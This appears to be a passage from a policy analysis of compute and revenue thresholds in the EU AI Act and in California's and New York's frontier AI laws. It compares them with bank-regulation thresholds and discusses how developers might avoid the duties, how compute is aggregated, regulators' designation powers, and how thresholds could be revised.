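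Fast growth weakens the incentive to stay below the revenue threshold. Suppose the extra duties above $500 million cost a company $5 million a year, and it keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. It would need another $25 million of annual revenue to cover the cost. A company whose revenue triples every year would add that much in about 16 days, while one growing by 5% a year, like the banks in earlier examples, would take a year. Few fast-growing companies would turn customers away to avoid a cost they could cover with a couple of weeks' growth.

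The same is probably true of developers competing to have the most capable model, who could lose customers, staff and investors to a rival if they stayed below a compute threshold. A company that is a year or two behind has less to lose. It may be content with a good, cheap model, and the compute it needs for one could be close to a legal threshold. So the bank evidence probably applies more to these followers than to the leading developers, who attract most of the attention.

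### No documented case of a developer staying below

The laws, the official guidance and the legal commentary on them document no case of a developer keeping a model below an AI trigger to avoid the duties. Several leading models had passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by early 2025, according to Epoch AI research figures cited in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). That was before the duties applied, so it doesn't show how developers respond to them.

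The Commission also reports that most of the relevant developers have signed its code of practice, a set of measures for meeting the duties. This suggests that leading developers would rather comply than shrink their models. But a developer that stayed below the threshold wouldn't count as relevant, so we can't infer from the signatures how many did.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Developers often keep their training compute secret. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list can't show which models stopped just short of the threshold.

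Avoidance may be easier to detect in release dates than in model sizes. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while those released from that date had to comply immediately. Releasing a model a week earlier could therefore have given a developer two more years to comply. A researcher could check whether more models than usual came out in late July 2025, and whether they were less finished than the developers' other releases. Even if both were true, companies might have rushed for commercial reasons.

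### Counting across a whole company

The state AI laws combine the revenue of companies under common control, much as the card-fee cap does with banks' assets. A small research company that belongs to a large technology group has to count the whole group's revenue.

The revenue test can miss developers with substantial resources. It doesn't count an investor's revenue if the investor has no control over the developer, however much computing power the investor supplies. A new company could also raise $3 billion, train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and have no revenue. It would have to publish the basic report but not a safety framework. If the aim is to spare companies that can't afford compliance, training spending would be a better measure than revenue of what this company can afford.

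Compute is harder to add up, because several companies can work on one model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company improves it with another 4 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above the Californian threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies. Similarly, a fintech can spread its customers among several small banks with different owners.

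New York's law makes such a split riskier, because its definition of a "person" includes a group of people acting in concert. California's AI law has no such definition. Under California's law, a court might still treat two companies as one developer if they had planned the split together, but a regulator would have an easier case in New York.

The EU counts more kinds of computation than the states do. A recital to the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes computation meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). The state definitions mention the original training run, fine-tuning and other changes to the model, but not synthetic data. A developer could use a lot of computation on a large model that writes training material for a smaller one, and the smaller model might stay below the states' threshold.

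Under the EU's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of firms that make small adjustments. But the more compute the original model took, the more another company can use to modify it without becoming a provider. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that company could use almost 2 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk for a new model. Adding a fixed upper limit to the one-third rule would prevent this.

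Guidance on smaller versions is stricter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a compact version of a larger model still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did. A developer therefore can't escape the basic duties just by releasing the compact version. The bank evidence supports following the product through related arrangements in this way, because looking only at ownership let fintechs keep their uncapped fees.

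### Measuring growth without delaying the duties

Once a model crosses a compute threshold, it stays above it, because its compute total never falls. Regulators therefore don't need the averages or four consecutive reports used for banks, which can shrink for a week in December.

AI duties can also apply before a model crosses the computing threshold. According to the European Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can usually predict a model's total before training starts. California likewise covers developers that have begun training and intend to pass the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, passed $100 billion in assets years before its first Fed-run stress test was due.

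The revenue thresholds in the state laws reintroduce some of the delay because they are based on the previous calendar year. A developer with $450 million of revenue in 2026 and $1.35 billion in 2027 wouldn't become a large developer until January 2028, and it may have released several powerful models by then. A company growing by 5% a year would be only slightly above the threshold after the same delay.

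A second, higher threshold, like the one that could end a fast-growing bank's phase-in early, would fix this. The full duties might start in the year after revenue passes $500 million, or within three months if it passes $1 billion. This would remove most of the preparation time for fast-growing companies without affecting slower ones.

Capability tests raise a different timing problem, because a developer that tests once a year could miss an important change if its models improve every few months. If it quadruples its training compute each year, testing at every doubling would mean a test about every six months. It would also make sense to test again after giving the model new tools or instructions, because these can make it more useful without further training.

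### Designating models below the line

A regulator that can designate individual firms or models doesn't have to rely on the threshold alone. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if it decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data among the criteria. Neither state law gives a regulator a comparable power over developers below the compute line.

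The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold also makes avoidance less attractive. If staying below the threshold saves a developer $5 million, a 40% chance of designation reduces the expected saving to $3 million. A developer whose model is designated may also have made the model worse without avoiding the duties.

This works only if the threat is credible, and the record in finance is not encouraging. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated few firms, and most of those designations didn't last. A court case over one AI model could easily outlast the model's commercial life. The LexisNexis summary describes the Commission as under-resourced, which would make it harder to examine many models below the threshold.

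Designation would probably work better if it first triggered only a modest duty. The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank suggested an "entrance exam" for fast-growing banks, and a regulator could similarly require outside testing of a model that seems unusually capable for its compute. The regulator would need less proof to require a test than to impose every duty at once, and it could use the results to decide whether the other duties should apply.

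A regulator also needs a way to exempt models that the threshold covers by mistake. In the EU, the developer must make the case for an exception and remains subject to the duties until the Commission notifies it that it has accepted the case, so developers gain little by drawing out the argument. Giving every AI model a review as long as the one for Zions would be expensive, but the cost would be manageable if only a few developers asked for one.

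### Revising a compute line

Inflation will slowly lower the $500 million revenue thresholds in real terms, as it has the $10 billion bank threshold. At 3% inflation a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money.

A compute threshold can become outdated much faster than a bank asset threshold, because training becomes more efficient while the largest training runs grow. Suppose the largest model today was trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold. Suppose also that each year, the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves and the compute used in the largest training run quadruples. The table shows both quantities in units of 10²⁴ operations, so the EU threshold is always 10.

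| | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to match today's model | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Compute of the largest model | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |

After three years, a developer could match today's best model with an eighth of the compute and stay far below the compute threshold. The threshold would also cover many models that were far from the most advanced, because most developers would be using more compute too. Two criticisms of a fixed threshold can therefore both be right. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that it could cover a growing number of developers, while LexisNexis stresses that efficiency and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) undermine it.

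Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose, as it did for banks. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise with the largest training runs, but one meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient. A dangerous ability doesn't normally become harmless because a rival has built a better model, although defences may improve.

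The existing laws mostly serve the first aim. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and California asks for definitions that apply to models "at the frontier". California's legislature acknowledged, however, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier could one day pose a catastrophic risk and might need another law. Lowering the threshold to cover these models would bring in many more developers, including some that could barely afford to comply. A separate, lighter requirement to test for specific dangerous abilities might be a better way to cover them.

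The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself, and must do so when technology makes it necessary, while in California only the legislature can change the figure. Earlier drafts of the California law would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but the final law instead has the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Congress raised the $50 billion bank threshold eight years after setting it. Over the same period, at the invented growth rates in the table, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall to less than 1% of its starting level.

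The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the California Department of Technology must consider, including whether a definition is simple, whether developers can tell in advance if it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour triggers based on compute over those based on capability, since nobody knows a model's test scores before training it. The criteria are sensible, but a simple, verifiable threshold may still miss the dangerous models.

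A regulator could use compute to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which need expensive safeguards. Crossing the compute threshold would then cost developers relatively little, so they would have less reason to stay just below it. Much of the incentive to avoid the rules would shift from limiting compute to influencing test results. Counting firms near a threshold, as in the bank research, would do little to detect this, and the regulator would need outside testers.
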